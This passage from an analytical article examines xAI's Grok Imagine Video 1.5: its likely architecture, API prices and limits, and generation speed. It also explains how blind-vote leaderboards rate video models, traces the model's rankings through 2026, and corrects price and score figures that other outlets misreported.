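References need a looser connection to the clip, which a model can provide by placing the images in its context as extra tokens that aren't assigned to any moment. The network can then use a face or a sofa from them wherever the prompt calls for it. With the compression in the table, a reference image at 720p would take 3,600 tokens and 14 of them would take 50,400, adding 39% to the tokens for the six-second clip itself. That may be why xAI limits videos with references to 720p, although the company has given no reason.

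The model lets users fix the last frame and keyframes of a video, which is the best technical evidence against a strictly sequential design. A model that generates frames in order, using only earlier frames, cannot steer the video toward a chosen final image. xAI says that the model "interpolates between the two" when a user fixes the first and last frames. Diffusion handles this easily because the model can keep any frame free of noise. A sequential model could do the same if it received the final image in advance, so the feature makes diffusion more likely but doesn't prove it.

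### Sound and picture together

The older way to add sound is to finish the video and then use a second model to generate a soundtrack for it. That can work for footsteps or rain, but speech is harder because the lip movements are already fixed. A joint model avoids this problem by generating video and sound together, so it can adjust the mouth movements and the timing of the words to fit each other.

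In a typical joint model, sound has its own compressor and latents. The model starts with noise in both the video and sound streams and removes it from both together, with connections that let each stream use information from the other. Shared time markers show which stretch of sound belongs to which frames. If a hammer lands two seconds into the clip, the model can match the sound to the impact because both have the same time marker.

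According to Ethan He, learning to align sound with video was hard. A caption can describe a video well without covering what happens at each second, but a sound that comes half a second late is plainly wrong. Sound also lacked good captions, because most models that describe videos could not understand audio, and language models were poor at describing the beat and tone of music. His standard was a description detailed enough for a deaf person to reconstruct the music.

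Ethan He said that speech is like text with a speaker's characteristics added, while music varies continuously and is harder to break into units. A model can therefore improve at dialogue and remain weak at music. In June, xAI claimed that Video 1.5 produces clearer and better-synced speech, but did not mention music.

Video 1.5 also accepts preset voices as references, so the model can condition its output on a voice as well as on pictures and text. xAI has not explained how it feeds the voice into the model.

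### Fewer steps

A flow-matching model typically needs about 100 steps to make a good video, and older diffusion models could need 1,000. Each step runs the entire network. Step distillation trains a second model to produce in a few steps what the original produces in many. Ethan He told Latent Space that Cosmos had versions with four and eight steps, and that one-step versions worked for simpler tasks. Going from 100 steps to eight cuts the main computation by more than 90%.

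A student can skip most of the work because, according to Ethan He, it has an easier subject to learn. The original model had to learn from the full variety of the internet, whereas the student only has to imitate one model of fixed size.

Developers often add a second network, a discriminator, trained to distinguish generated videos from real ones. The student then learns to produce video that looks real, without having to match a particular clip. This keeps images sharp with few steps, but the student may lose some of the original model's variety.

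xAI has not said how it nearly doubled generation speed in Video 1.5 Fast. Distillation is an obvious candidate, since halving the number of steps would have about that effect, but a smaller network, more efficient software or more chips for each request could also explain it. If xAI distilled the model further, Fast could differ from the standard model in motion and fine detail as well as speed.

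By mid-November, xAI was also offering developers the cheaper Video 1.5 Lite, which is almost certainly the unnamed budget model that Vercel dated to October 1. This makes it less likely that Fast had come to the API under another name. Lite produces clips of the same maximum length and resolution as the standard model, so it is probably cheaper because it uses a smaller network, fewer steps or both.

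## Price, limits and generation speed

xAI charges developers for each second of video that Video 1.5 generates, at a rate that rises with resolution. In late November 2026, xAI listed $0.08 per second at 480p, $0.14 at 720p and $0.25 at 1080p, plus $0.01 for each input image. The 480p and 720p rates go back to the preview, as The Context reported in June in *Grok Imagine 1.5 Shows the Real Pricing Shape of API Video*. The price covers sound. Clips come with an audio track unless the developer turns it off, and preset voices cost nothing extra.

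### Cost per clip and per usable minute

Video 1.5 costs much more than the previous model. The table compares its prices with those xAI listed for the previous model in mid-June.

| Item | Previous model | Video 1.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second at 480p | $0.05 | $0.08 | 60% |
| One second at 720p | $0.07 | $0.14 | 100% |
| One second at 1080p | Not offered | $0.25 | n/a |
| One input image | $0.002 | $0.01 | 400% |
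| 10-second 720p clip from one image | $0.702 | $1.41 | 101% |

In January, xAI promoted its API partly on price. Its June 16 announcement of Video 1.5 covered sound, motion and speed, but did not mention that the 720p price had doubled.

Higher resolutions are cheaper per pixel. A 720p frame has about 2.25 times as many pixels as a 480p frame but costs 1.75 times as much, and the step from 720p to 1080p is similar.

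The price of one clip understates the cost of a finished video, because people throw away many attempts. Suppose a developer makes 10-second clips at 720p and keeps one in four. A usable minute takes six good clips and therefore 24 attempts, which cost 24 × $1.41 = $33.84. In general, if $p$ is the price per second, $d$ the length of each clip in seconds, $i$ the image charge and $k$ the share of clips kept, a usable minute costs

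$$C = \frac{60}{d}\cdot\frac{pd+i}{k}$$

The one-in-four success rate is only an illustration, and a difficult shot may take many more attempts. At that rate, a usable minute from the previous model costs $16.85. To match that cost with Video 1.5, a developer would have to keep one in two clips. Doubling the success rate is a large improvement to expect from better motion and physics, although fewer bad clips also save reviewing time.

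xAI charges developers for a video that its content filter blocks after generation, according to documentation from EmpirioLabs, which resells access to the model. A request that fails before a video is generated costs nothing. Technical failures seem to be uncommon. The *SpaceXAI* page on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to AI companies, showed 99.14% availability over three days in mid-November, counting errors and empty responses as failures.

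Drafting at 480p would cut the cost of the 24 attempts to $19.44, but xAI's guide to video generation doesn't describe a way to regenerate a chosen draft at a higher resolution. The developer would have to enlarge it with other software or try again at full price. The guide recommends Video 1.5 Lite for simple videos because it has the lowest price per second. If Lite is the budget model in Vercel's catalog, its price starts at $0.02 per second. Lite's 1080p output is enlarged 720p video.

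### Conflicting prices in the press

Several news sites reported the wrong price in June. StreamingMeme's *xAI launches Grok Video 1.5 at 86% lower price than Sora* (2026) listed 720p video at both $4.20 per minute and $0.14 per second, but $0.14 per second is $8.40 per minute. The $4.20 figure is the 720p price of the previous model, which cost $0.07 per second, and DeepLearning.AI's article had correctly reported it for that model months earlier.

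The 86% in the headline appears to come from comparing $4.20 per minute with $30 per minute, DeepLearning.AI's figure for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. Both prices are wrong for a comparison at 720p. RCTV's *AI Video Weekly Roundup* (2026) listed Sora 2 Pro at $0.30 per second, or $18 per minute, at that resolution, which makes Video 1.5 about 53% cheaper.

RCTV made a different mistake about Video 1.5, reporting a flat rate of $0.08 per second "regardless of resolution" and saying that the $0.14 figure was not in xAI's documentation. The Context had already quoted both prices from that documentation. The confusion probably arose because xAI's page shows "$0.08 per second" in large type near the top and lists the prices by resolution further down. The mistake affected RCTV's conclusion that Video 1.5 was cheaper than Google's Veo 3.1 Fast, which it listed at $0.10 per second. At 720p, Video 1.5 costs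 40% more than that.

Some resellers charge more than xAI does. EmpirioLabs' *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 API* lists $0.096, $0.168 and $0.30 per second for the three resolutions, 20% above xAI's prices, and a fee per input image that is five times xAI's. WaveSpeedAI's *X Ai Grok Imagine Video V1.5 Image To Video* lists the same prices as xAI, but WaveSpeedAI rounds a clip's length up to the next whole second. Its longest 720p clip, at 15 seconds, costs $2.11.

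### Rivals at the same resolution

The best price comparison comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed prices per minute for many models in late August. It listed Video 1.5 at $8.40. According to a footnote, the prices are for 1080p video, but $8.40 is xAI's 720p price, and a minute at 1080p costs $15.

Three rivals on the list are also labeled 720p, and all cost more per minute than Video 1.5. Seedance 2.0 cost $9.07, or 8% more, Kling 3.0 Omni cost $13.44, and Kling 3.0 cost $15.60, or 86% more.

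For most other models, the list does not make clear which resolution the price is for. Several are listed at lower prices than Video 1.5, including MiniMax H3 at $7.80, Google's Gemini Omni Flash at $6.00 and Google's Veo 3.1 Lite at $4.80. If those prices are for 1080p, the gap at equal resolution is larger. The Veo 3.1 Lite price probably is for 1080p, because a developer who complained on Google's forum, in *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"*, had paid $0.40 for eight seconds at 720p, which is only $3.00 per minute.

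RCTV's June price for Veo 3.1 Fast comes to $6.00 per minute, while Artificial Analysis listed $9.00 in August. Google had announced a price cut for the model, effective April 7, in *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*, so the higher figure may be out of date, or it may be for a higher resolution.

At 720p, Video 1.5 was slightly cheaper than Seedance and much cheaper than Kling, but Google sold cheaper models that also generate sound. xAI's previous model cost half as much as Video 1.5.

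### Limits on length, shape and volume

Some of the API's limits changed considerably between June and November, but the maximum clip length stayed the same.

| Limit | Preview, June 2026 | Regular release, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 1 to 15 seconds | 1 to 15 seconds |
| Highest resolution | 720p | 1080p, or 720p with references |
| Shape of image-to-video clips | Same as the starting image | Same as the starting image |
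| Written prompt | Required | Optional with a starting image |
| Request limit for a new customer | 60 per minute | 10 per second |
| Server regions | Two in the US, one in Europe | Two in the US |

Runware, another reseller, is the source for the June limits on length, aspect ratio and prompts. The previous model could already generate 15-second clips through the API, so Video 1.5 did not raise the maximum length. In November, developers still had to use the previous model to extend a finished clip, and its maximum resolution is 720p.

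For text-to-video, developers can choose from nine aspect ratios, including 21:9 for a cinema look and 5:2 for web banners. When they start from an image, the video keeps the image's aspect ratio. Vercel had warned that overriding it would stretch the picture, but by November the API ignored the setting, according to xAI's guide. To get a 21:9 clip from an image with a different ratio, developers have to crop or redraw the image first.

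The request limit rose most. According to Tech Dev Notes, xAI restated its limits per second on June 24 so that customers could not use up a minute's allowance in one burst. The limit for Video 1.5 became one request per second, and xAI raised it to 10 on July 10, according to the same log. xAI's *Rate Limits* explains that the company calculates the limit per second by dividing a customer's allowance per minute by 48. By that formula, 10 requests per second is equivalent to an allowance of about 480 per minute, eight times the preview's limit.

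A table on the same page shows the video limit rising with a customer's total spending, up to 158 requests per second after $5,000. But according to the text above the table, these tiers apply only to text, embedding and voice models, and video customers are asked to contact the sales team. A company planning a large project may therefore not get an automatic increase.

At the basic limit of 480 requests a minute, generating 10-second 720p clips would cost about $677 a minute, so most developers will exceed their budget before they reach the limit. The loss of the European region could matter more to companies that have to process data within the EU. xAI gives no reason for the loss on its model page for Video 1.5.

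### How fast is it?

In its June 16 announcement, xAI said that Video 1.5 Fast "almost doubles generation speed", producing a six-second 720p video in about 25 seconds, down from "40+ seconds" with the previous model. A drop from 40 seconds to 25 would make generation 1.6 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require a starting point of 50 seconds, so "almost doubles" is fair if the previous model took 47 or 48 seconds, but generous if it took 41.

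xAI did not say how many videos it had timed, how busy its servers were, or whether the figures were averages. They also apply only to Fast, although xAI's comparison graphic labels the newer model simply "Grok Imagine Video 1.5". RCTV misread the comparison and reported that the 40-second figure was for the preview.

The speed gain still helps anyone who makes many attempts. If one in four six-second clips is kept, a usable minute takes 40 attempts. Run one after another, they would take about 17 minutes at 25 seconds each and 27 minutes at 40 seconds each.

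Independent timings exist only for the API models, and their conditions do not match xAI's.

| Source of timing | Model | Clip | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, June | Video 1.5 Fast | 6 seconds, 720p | About 25 seconds |
| xAI, June | Previous model | 6 seconds, 720p | 40+ seconds |
| Design Arena, June | Video 1.5 preview | Not stated | 41.2 seconds on average |
| OpenRouter, November | Video 1.5 | Not stated | 33.9 seconds (median) |
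| Artificial Analysis, early 2026 | Previous model | Not stated | 110.1 seconds on average |

Design Arena, a site where people vote on the output of AI models, timed the preview at 41.2 seconds. The Grok account published the figure in a post on X, which Blockchain.News' *Grok Imagine Video tops Design Arena* (2026) summarized on June 8. xAI's figure of 25 seconds is for Fast, so the two don't conflict. Design Arena's figure looks similar to xAI's for the previous model, but we can't tell whether the preview was any faster without knowing the length and resolution of the clips.

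OpenRouter's data is more informative because it also includes a rate. In mid-November, the standard model produced a median of 9.4 seconds of video per minute of waiting. xAI's figures are equivalent to 14.4 seconds per minute for Fast and at most 9 for the previous model. At OpenRouter's rate, a six-second clip would take about 38 seconds, slightly less than the "40+" that xAI gave for the previous model.

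This estimate is rough because OpenRouter's customers chose their own lengths and resolutions, and many may have used the default 480p, which is faster to generate. Sending requests through an intermediary also adds a little time. Still, developers have no reason, based on this data, to expect the near-doubling that xAI claimed for the app.

Combining timings from different sources can be misleading. Comparing Artificial Analysis's figure for the previous model, reported in DeepLearning.AI's article, with Design Arena's 41.2 seconds for Video 1.5 would make the new model look 2.7 times as fast. But xAI put the previous model at a little over 40 seconds for a six-second clip, so Artificial Analysis probably timed longer clips or busier servers. A fair test would run both models many times over the same period, using the same images, prompts, clip length and resolution.

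xAI's own advice to developers is more cautious than its announcement. Its November guide warns that a video can take "up to several minutes", depending on the prompt, length and resolution, and the company's software waits 10 minutes by default before giving up.

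## How blind-vote leaderboards rate video models

A blind-vote leaderboard ranks AI models by how often people prefer their output when they don't know which model made it. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper about the site that became Arena, describes the method for chatbots. Arena, Artificial Analysis and Design Arena have used the same approach to rank Video 1.5.

### A single vote

On Arena, a user logs in, uploads a picture and writes a prompt, and the site sends both to two models. The clips usually last five to eight seconds and can take up to 10 minutes to arrive, according to Arena's help page of March 2026. At that time Arena allowed each user two generations a day, which limited how many votes one account could cast. The user has to view both clips before voting, and the models' names appear after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast once the names are visible do not count.

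A vote records which clip the user preferred, but not the reason. One user may have liked how the helmet's crest moved, and another the sound of the wind or the color of the sky. A high overall rating is therefore good evidence that people like a model's clips, but weak evidence for a specific claim such as better physics.

Artificial Analysis partly addresses this limitation by also ranking models on specific abilities. According to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, it tags each prompt with the main ability tested, such as physics, audio synchronization, or dialogue and lip sync, and publishes a separate ranking for each tag once that tag has enough votes. These rankings bear more directly on xAI's claims than an overall score does.

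### From votes to ratings

All three sites now use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every competitor a rating and assumes that the gap between two ratings determines how often one beats the other. If model A's rating is $d$ points higher than model B's, the expected share of votes for A is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

| Gap $d$ | $10^{-d/400}$ | Expected share for the higher-rated model |
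|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.944 | 1 / 1.944 = 51.4% |
| 50 points | 0.750 | 1 / 1.750 = 57.1% |
| 100 points | 0.562 | 1 / 1.562 = 64.0% |

A 10-point lead is barely better than a coin toss. Even at 100 points, more than a third of voters prefer the lower-rated model.

To find the ratings, the software works backward from the votes. It looks for the set of ratings that makes the recorded results most probable, which means maximizing

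$$\ell = \sum_{\text{votes}} \log \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_w-R_l)/400}}$$

where $R_w$ is the winner's rating and $R_l$ the loser's. With only two models the answer is simple: if A wins 64 of 100 votes, the best estimate of the gap is 100 points.

The method can also compare two models that voters have never seen side by side. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should be 200 above C and win 76% of votes against it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this step assumes consistent preferences. That assumption may not hold for video, because voters could prefer A to B for its motion, B to C for its sound, and C to A for its sharpness.

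The sites still tend to call their ratings Elo scores, after the chess system, which uses the same formula for expected results. Chess ratings are updated after each game because players get better or worse. An AI model normally stays the same after release, so a site can calculate its ratings from all the votes at once. LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, announced the switch from Elo updates to Bradley-Terry in a December 2023 post, *Chatbot Arena*.

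A study described in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) supports the change. The researchers found that Elo rankings depended heavily on settings chosen by whoever ran the system, while Bradley-Terry has no such settings. They recommended Bradley-Terry for large sets of votes in which every model has had a similar number of comparisons. When the numbers are uneven, a newer model can look stronger than it is. Video 1.5 was a newer model in June 2026, when people had been voting on its rivals for months. Arena tries to correct the imbalance by giving less weight to matchups that occur often.

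### Confidence intervals and rank ranges

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so sites usually publish a 95% confidence interval with it. If a site could repeat the whole vote many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rating. For two closely matched models that have met $n$ times, the interval for the gap between them is roughly

$$\pm \frac{681}{\sqrt{n}}\ \text{points}$$

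That is ±48 points after 200 votes, ±22 after 1,000 and ±11 after 4,000. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many votes.

Intervals can shrink more slowly than the vote count alone would suggest. On Arena's board of February 10, 2026, the top xAI entry, almost certainly the previous model at 720p, had 1402 ± 9 points from 13,668 votes. On March 6, it had 1404 ± 6 from 66,616 votes. With nearly five times as many votes, the interval should have shrunk to about ±4, but the ratings of the model's opponents are uncertain too, and Arena's reweighting widens the intervals further.

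Arena uses the intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals whose entire intervals lie above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of rivals whose upper limits are above its lower limit. In February, the lower limit for xAI's model was 1393. Three rivals had upper limits above that, so its range was first to fourth. One of the three was rated only 1381, but its interval reached 1394. By March, the xAI model's lower limit had risen to 1398 and only two rivals had upper limits above it, so its range narrowed to first to third. The model ranked first on both dates, but neither leaderboard clearly showed that it was the best.

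Artificial Analysis calculates its overall rank ranges by simulating the whole leaderboard many times. It warns that its confidence intervals may be slightly too narrow, because they treat every vote as independent even when several come from the same person or prompt. Its older intervals were probably even narrower. Google's Veo 3.1 had an interval of ±7 in late August, from 8,428 votes, and ±17 in October, from 3,499. The drop in votes explains an increase only to about ±11. The rest probably comes from a stricter calculation, introduced that autumn, which includes the uncertainty in every other model's rating.

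### Why early ratings move

Luck affects a model's score most when it has few votes. A new model may happen to face unusually weak opponents or get prompts that suit it. People are also more likely to report a new model's score when it is surprisingly high, and on average such scores fall as more votes come in, even if the model stays the same.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can join the leaderboard. If its developer tested the model anonymously before release, the score is labeled "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Under Design Arena's *Methodology*, a model typically loses its preliminary status after 200 comparisons. By the rule above, a rating based on 200 comparisons could still be off by almost 50 points.

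Ratings can also move when a site changes its rules. Arena at first ran its video votes on the chat service Discord, where people could vote on clips that someone else had requested. In January 2026 it added votes from its website and warned that scores might shift as the audience grew. On March 10 it announced that only the person who wrote the prompt could now vote, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Video 1.5 arrived after both changes, but the previous model joined in late January, so some of its early votes may have come from Discord users who hadn't written the prompt.

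### How the three boards differ

| | Arena | Artificial Analysis, with sound | Design Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | The logged-in user who wrote the prompt | Evaluators the company has screened | Members of the public |
| Who supplies the prompt | The voter | Artificial Analysis, from a set of 1,000 image-and-prompt pairs | The voter |
| Is sound heard? | Only if the model produces it | Yes, and evaluators are asked to wear headphones | Not stated |
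| What fixes the scale | A constant of 1000, with no anchor model named | Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), set at 1000 | No anchor model named |

Artificial Analysis controls voting conditions most tightly. Its evaluators see the starting image next to the prompt, along with short hints about what to judge, and cannot vote until each clip has played for at least eight seconds. The company adjusts all soundtracks to the same average loudness so no model wins by being louder. It deliberately uses hard prompts because frontier models all handle simple requests well. Its leaderboard therefore tests difficult shots better than it tests what most people ask for, which Arena probably captures more faithfully.

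*Image Generators in the Arena* reported that the general public judged Artificial Analysis' first arena, which was for still images. In *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, its video board as of October 2026, the company said that ratings with sound used only votes from its own validated evaluators. The silent board also counted public votes from before January 1, 2026. In August, however, the page for the with-sound board had credited "blind user votes". Either the company dropped the public votes between August and October, which would help explain why most models had fewer votes in October, or the August description was imprecise.

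In each session, Design Arena gives one prompt to four models, and the user judges five pairs in a small knockout tournament that ranks the models from first to fourth. All five votes reflect one person's taste and one prompt, so they contain less information than five votes from different people. The site counts every vote equally and filters none out.

Sound complicates Arena's results in particular, because its image-to-video board ranks models that produce silent clips against models that produce sound. On December 1, 2026, Veo 3 with audio was 23rd on that board and Veo 3 without it was 33rd. It makes sense for voters to reward sound, since it is useful to users, but a model's rating then combines picture and sound in unknown proportions, and xAI claimed to have improved both.

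### Why scores don't transfer between boards

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every model would leave all the predictions the same, so each site has to decide where to set its scale. Arena multiplies its results by 400 and adds 1000, which LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls "a purely cosmetic transformation". (LMArena is Arena's former name.)

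Scores from different leaderboards can't be compared directly. Google's Gemini Omni Flash had 1182 points on Artificial Analysis's with-sound board and 1365 on its silent board in late August, and 1466 on Arena on December 1. These differences don't show that sound made the model worse or that Arena's voters liked it more. Even the same votes can produce different scores, depending on the rating formula. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments of AI output, listed Veo 3 at 1451 under Bradley-Terry and 1135 under Elo in the same table.

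Comparing scores from two versions of the same board can be just as misleading. In August, Artificial Analysis anchored its with-sound board by fixing Seedance 1.5 pro at 1000, and Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) had 1072. By October, the anchor was Kling, fixed at 1000. That change alone would have lowered every score by 72 points and left the gaps between models the same. Video 1.5 fell only 44 points, from 1111 to 1067, so its lead over Kling grew from 39 points to 67, which raised its expected share of votes against Kling from 56% to 60%. The votes behind the ratings had also changed. The clips may have changed too, since the price listed for Video 1.5 had moved from xAI's 720p rate to its 1080p rate.

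Score gaps and ranks are safer to compare between two leaderboards than the scores themselves, provided both include the same models. A model can fall three places because three better models were added, even if it performs just as well against the older ones.

### Private testing and selective disclosure

The most detailed criticism of these boards concerns chatbots. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million votes on 243 models from Arena's chatbot board. They found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores raises the published score, even if all the versions are equally good.

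The dispute is mainly about how much testing multiple versions raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported gains of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread in quality between versions. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

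If versions differ only by luck, the calculations support Arena's position on the size of the effect. After 3,000 votes, the standard deviation of a score due to chance is about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such scores will be about 14 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would need a standard deviation of about 65, far more than chance produces at normal vote counts. Differences in quality could produce that spread, but then the company is partly choosing a better model, which benefits its customers if it releases that version.

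Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model that answers questions about images. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, but the test still shows that luck can move a model several places.

Both sides have commercial interests. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies and reported in 2026 that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million.

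Private testing also happens with video. When Arena moved its video votes to the web, it told users that they might see unreleased models under codenames. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force when Video 1.5 appeared, let companies test several versions before release and see the results privately. It did not require them to publish the scores of versions they dropped. No one appears to have measured how much this raises video ratings.

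### Uneven exposure

Arena shows some models more often than others. For chatbots, Singh and colleagues found that an xAI model appeared in up to 22% of a day's votes, while the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Arena responded that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and it says reweighting keeps the scores unbiased.

The same pattern appears in video. Between February 10 and March 6, 2026, Arena's image-to-video leaderboard gained 124,355 votes and the top xAI entry gained 52,948, so that entry took part in roughly 43% of the new comparisons. This should not raise its score directly, but it narrows the score's confidence interval and gives xAI more examples of what voters ask for.

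Such data may help a company tune its models. When Singh and colleagues trained a chatbot with more Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that the test used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. The result also may not apply to video models, and xAI's promise not to train on API media may prevent it from using the data this way.

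### Voters and surface polish

Arena has acknowledged that its voters may not be typical. It said that Discord had limited who could take part in its video votes, and that the quality of the data depended on who contributed. Moving to the web brought in more people, but visitors to an AI testing site are still likely to be more interested in AI than the average viewer. Design Arena advertises voters in more than 190 countries, though that does not make them representative. Artificial Analysis screens its evaluators, which addresses careless voting, but they may not share the taste of a film editor or an advertiser.

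Critics also worry that voters reward surface polish. The best-known case again involves a chatbot, Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025 Arena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version and tightened its rules.

Arena's video leaderboards offer a rough measure of how much sharpness affects votes. The February board had two xAI entries, evidently the previous model at 720p and at 480p, with 1402 and 1380 points. The 720p version's 22-point lead corresponds to about 53% of votes in a direct comparison. Voters seem to reward sharpness, but more than doubling the number of pixels gained the model only a few extra votes in every hundred.

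## Where Video 1.5 ranked from May to December 2026

Video 1.5 entered Arena's image-to-video board in first place at the end of May 2026 and was 11th by December 1. Its rating fell by only 20 points, and most of the models above it were newer. On Artificial Analysis's board for video with sound, it went from second to ninth but fell little relative to the models it first competed with.

The last column of the table converts the gap between Video 1.5 and the leading model into an expected share of votes.

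| Date | Board | Rank | Rating | Leader | Expected votes against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Arena | 1st | 1,473 | Video 1.5 | n/a |
| June 8 | Design Arena | 1st | 1,357 | Video 1.5 | n/a |
| June 8 | Artificial Analysis, with sound | 2nd | 1,110 | Seedance 2.0 (1,194) | 38% |
| June 22 | Artificial Analysis, with sound | 2nd | 1,113 | Seedance 2.0 (1,194) | 39% |
| Late August | Artificial Analysis, with sound | 4th | 1,111 | Seedance 2.0 (1,191) | 39% |
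| Late August | Artificial Analysis, without sound | 4th | 1,328 | Gemini Omni Flash (1,365) | 45% |
| October | Artificial Analysis, with sound, new version | 9th | 1,067 | MiniMax H3 (1,140) | 40% |
| December 1 | Arena | 11th of 51 | 1,453 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (1,510) | 42% |

The ratings are comparable only within one board and version.

### First place on Arena

Arena announced the result in a post on X, the text of which is preserved on traeai, a site that summarizes AI news. Arena put the 720p preview 52 points above the previous model at the same resolution, and ahead of Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse. A follow-up post, reproduced by traeai (2026), is stamped 12:03 a.m. on May 31. If that time is in UTC, Arena posted it on the afternoon of May 30 in California, and May 30 is the date in the model's version name.

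Given Arena's 1,000-vote minimum, people must have been voting on Video 1.5 before its name was public, presumably under a codename.

xAI's previous model had also led this board, in February and March, and Magic Hour's *Image to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026), which collects scores from several sites, still ranked it first on April 6. In its post, Arena calls Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse "the best video models", so one or both had probably overtaken xAI's earlier model by late May.

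A 52-point lead means voters should prefer Video 1.5 to the previous model about 57% of the time. That is a solid gain for four months' work, but Video 1.5 also costs twice as much.

### How it fell to 11th

Ten models were above Video 1.5 on December 1, and seven of them had joined the board after it. Arena's changelog dates five of the arrivals:

- MiniMax H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, on August 3
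- ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 on August 17
- Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash on August 27
- Alibaba's Wan 3.0 on September 2
- HiDream-O1-Video-1.0 on September 30

Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, the December leader, came later in the autumn. Kling 4.0 reached Arena's boards on November 30, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). It ranked second a day later, so that rating is very early.

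The remaining three are Seedance 2.0, SkyReels V4 and the first Gemini Omni Flash. Seedance 2.0 is the only clear case of an older rival overtaking Video 1.5, because Arena had explicitly ranked it lower in May. By December it led by 26 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of votes between the two. HappyHorse 1.0, the other rival in Arena's post, was still 10 points behind Video 1.5.

If Video 1.5 had kept its early score of 1,473, it would have been ninth in December. The drop in its score therefore accounts for two of the ten places it lost. Strong new models and the rise of Seedance 2.0 account for the other eight. Video 1.5 probably lost the lead by early August, when MiniMax H3 joined, since that model's December rating of 1,495 is well above 1,473.

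Video 1.5, in 11th place, is 57 points behind the December leader and should win about 42% of votes against it. A user who compared the two on a single prompt could easily prefer Video 1.5.

### Was the 20-point drop real?

The early score of 1,473 was based on more than 5,500 votes, according to an anonymous AI review site that is the only source for that count. On Arena's March 6 board, models with 4,000 to 10,000 votes had confidence intervals of ±11 to ±15 points. A 20-point drop is slightly larger than those margins, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, though a high debut score is often partly luck.

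If Video 1.5's score of 1,473 and its 52-point lead over the previous model date from the same moment, the previous model's score was 1,421 then. It was 1,410 on Arena's December board, so it had also dropped, by 11 points. Video 1.5's lead had narrowed to 43 points, and its expected share of votes against the previous model had fallen from 57% to 56%. The nine-point change in the lead is well within the margin of error.

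The December lead is probably the better estimate, because it is based on six more months of voting. Arena's rating scale also seems to have been steady from April to December. Magic Hour listed April Arena scores of 1300 for Seedance 1.5 Pro, 1255 for Hailuo 2.3 and 1404 for the previous Grok model. By December all three had risen by six to eight points.

Some of xAI's later improvements could not have affected Video 1.5's Arena rating. The entry is still labeled 720p, although xAI added native 1080p in July. The agent xAI launched in September has a separate entry on Arena's text-to-video board. A 1080p version might score higher, but resolution does not explain why Video 1.5 ranks below two of ByteDance's Seedance models, which are also 720p entries.

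Arena also plots score against median cost per video. In December the previous model, at $0.56, was still on the frontier, meaning no plotted model scored higher for the same price or less. Video 1.5, at $1.12, was not on the frontier because Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash scored higher and cost less.

### Where the score of 1,404 came from

Several sites gave Video 1.5 a debut score of 1,404. Basenor reported that it ranked first on Artificial Analysis with a rating of "1404 ±6". Atlas Cloud repeated both claims, citing another video service's blog. On June 22, RCTV wrote that the model had debuted at 1,404 on the with-sound board on June 8 and had since "settled" to 1,113.

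RCTV itself had reported a different figure on June 8, when its roundup put Video 1.5 second on the with-sound board with 1,110 points, behind Seedance 2.0 with 1,194. A score of 1,404 would have placed Video 1.5 210 points ahead of Seedance, enough to win 77% of votes between the two. Its score would then have had to fall 291 points in two weeks while Seedance's stayed the same.

The 1,404 figure is the previous model's Arena score. That model had 1,404 ± 6 on March 6 and still had 1,404 in Magic Hour's April table. Someone apparently attributed the score to Video 1.5 and reported it alongside the 52-point gain from Arena's announcement. The two figures are incompatible, because a 52-point gain to 1,404 would put the previous model at 1,352, far below its actual rating that spring.

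This mistake is easy to make because both sites use nearly the same name for their boards. Arena calls its board the Image-to-Video Arena, and Artificial Analysis refers to its own as the "Image to Video Arena", so without a link a reader can't tell which board the name refers to.

A launch article from Blockchain.News gave another figure, a first-place rating of 1,330 in the "Image-to-Video Arena". That doesn't match Arena's early score either, but it is close to the 1,328 that Video 1.5 had on Artificial Analysis's silent board in August. The article may have combined a rank from one site with a rating from the other.

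### Which "#1" claim was true?

Video 1.5 ranked first on Arena's image-to-video board from about May 31 into early June. It also ranked first on Design Arena on June 8, according to a post from the Grok account. It was second on Artificial Analysis's with-sound board in the June readings.

RCTV rejected the "#1" claim because it checked Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. It read that leaderboard correctly, but the claim originally came from Arena, which was describing its own leaderboard. RCTV also attributed the claim to xAI's launch materials. xAI's June 3 announcement doesn't mention a ranking, so RCTV may have had posts on X in mind.

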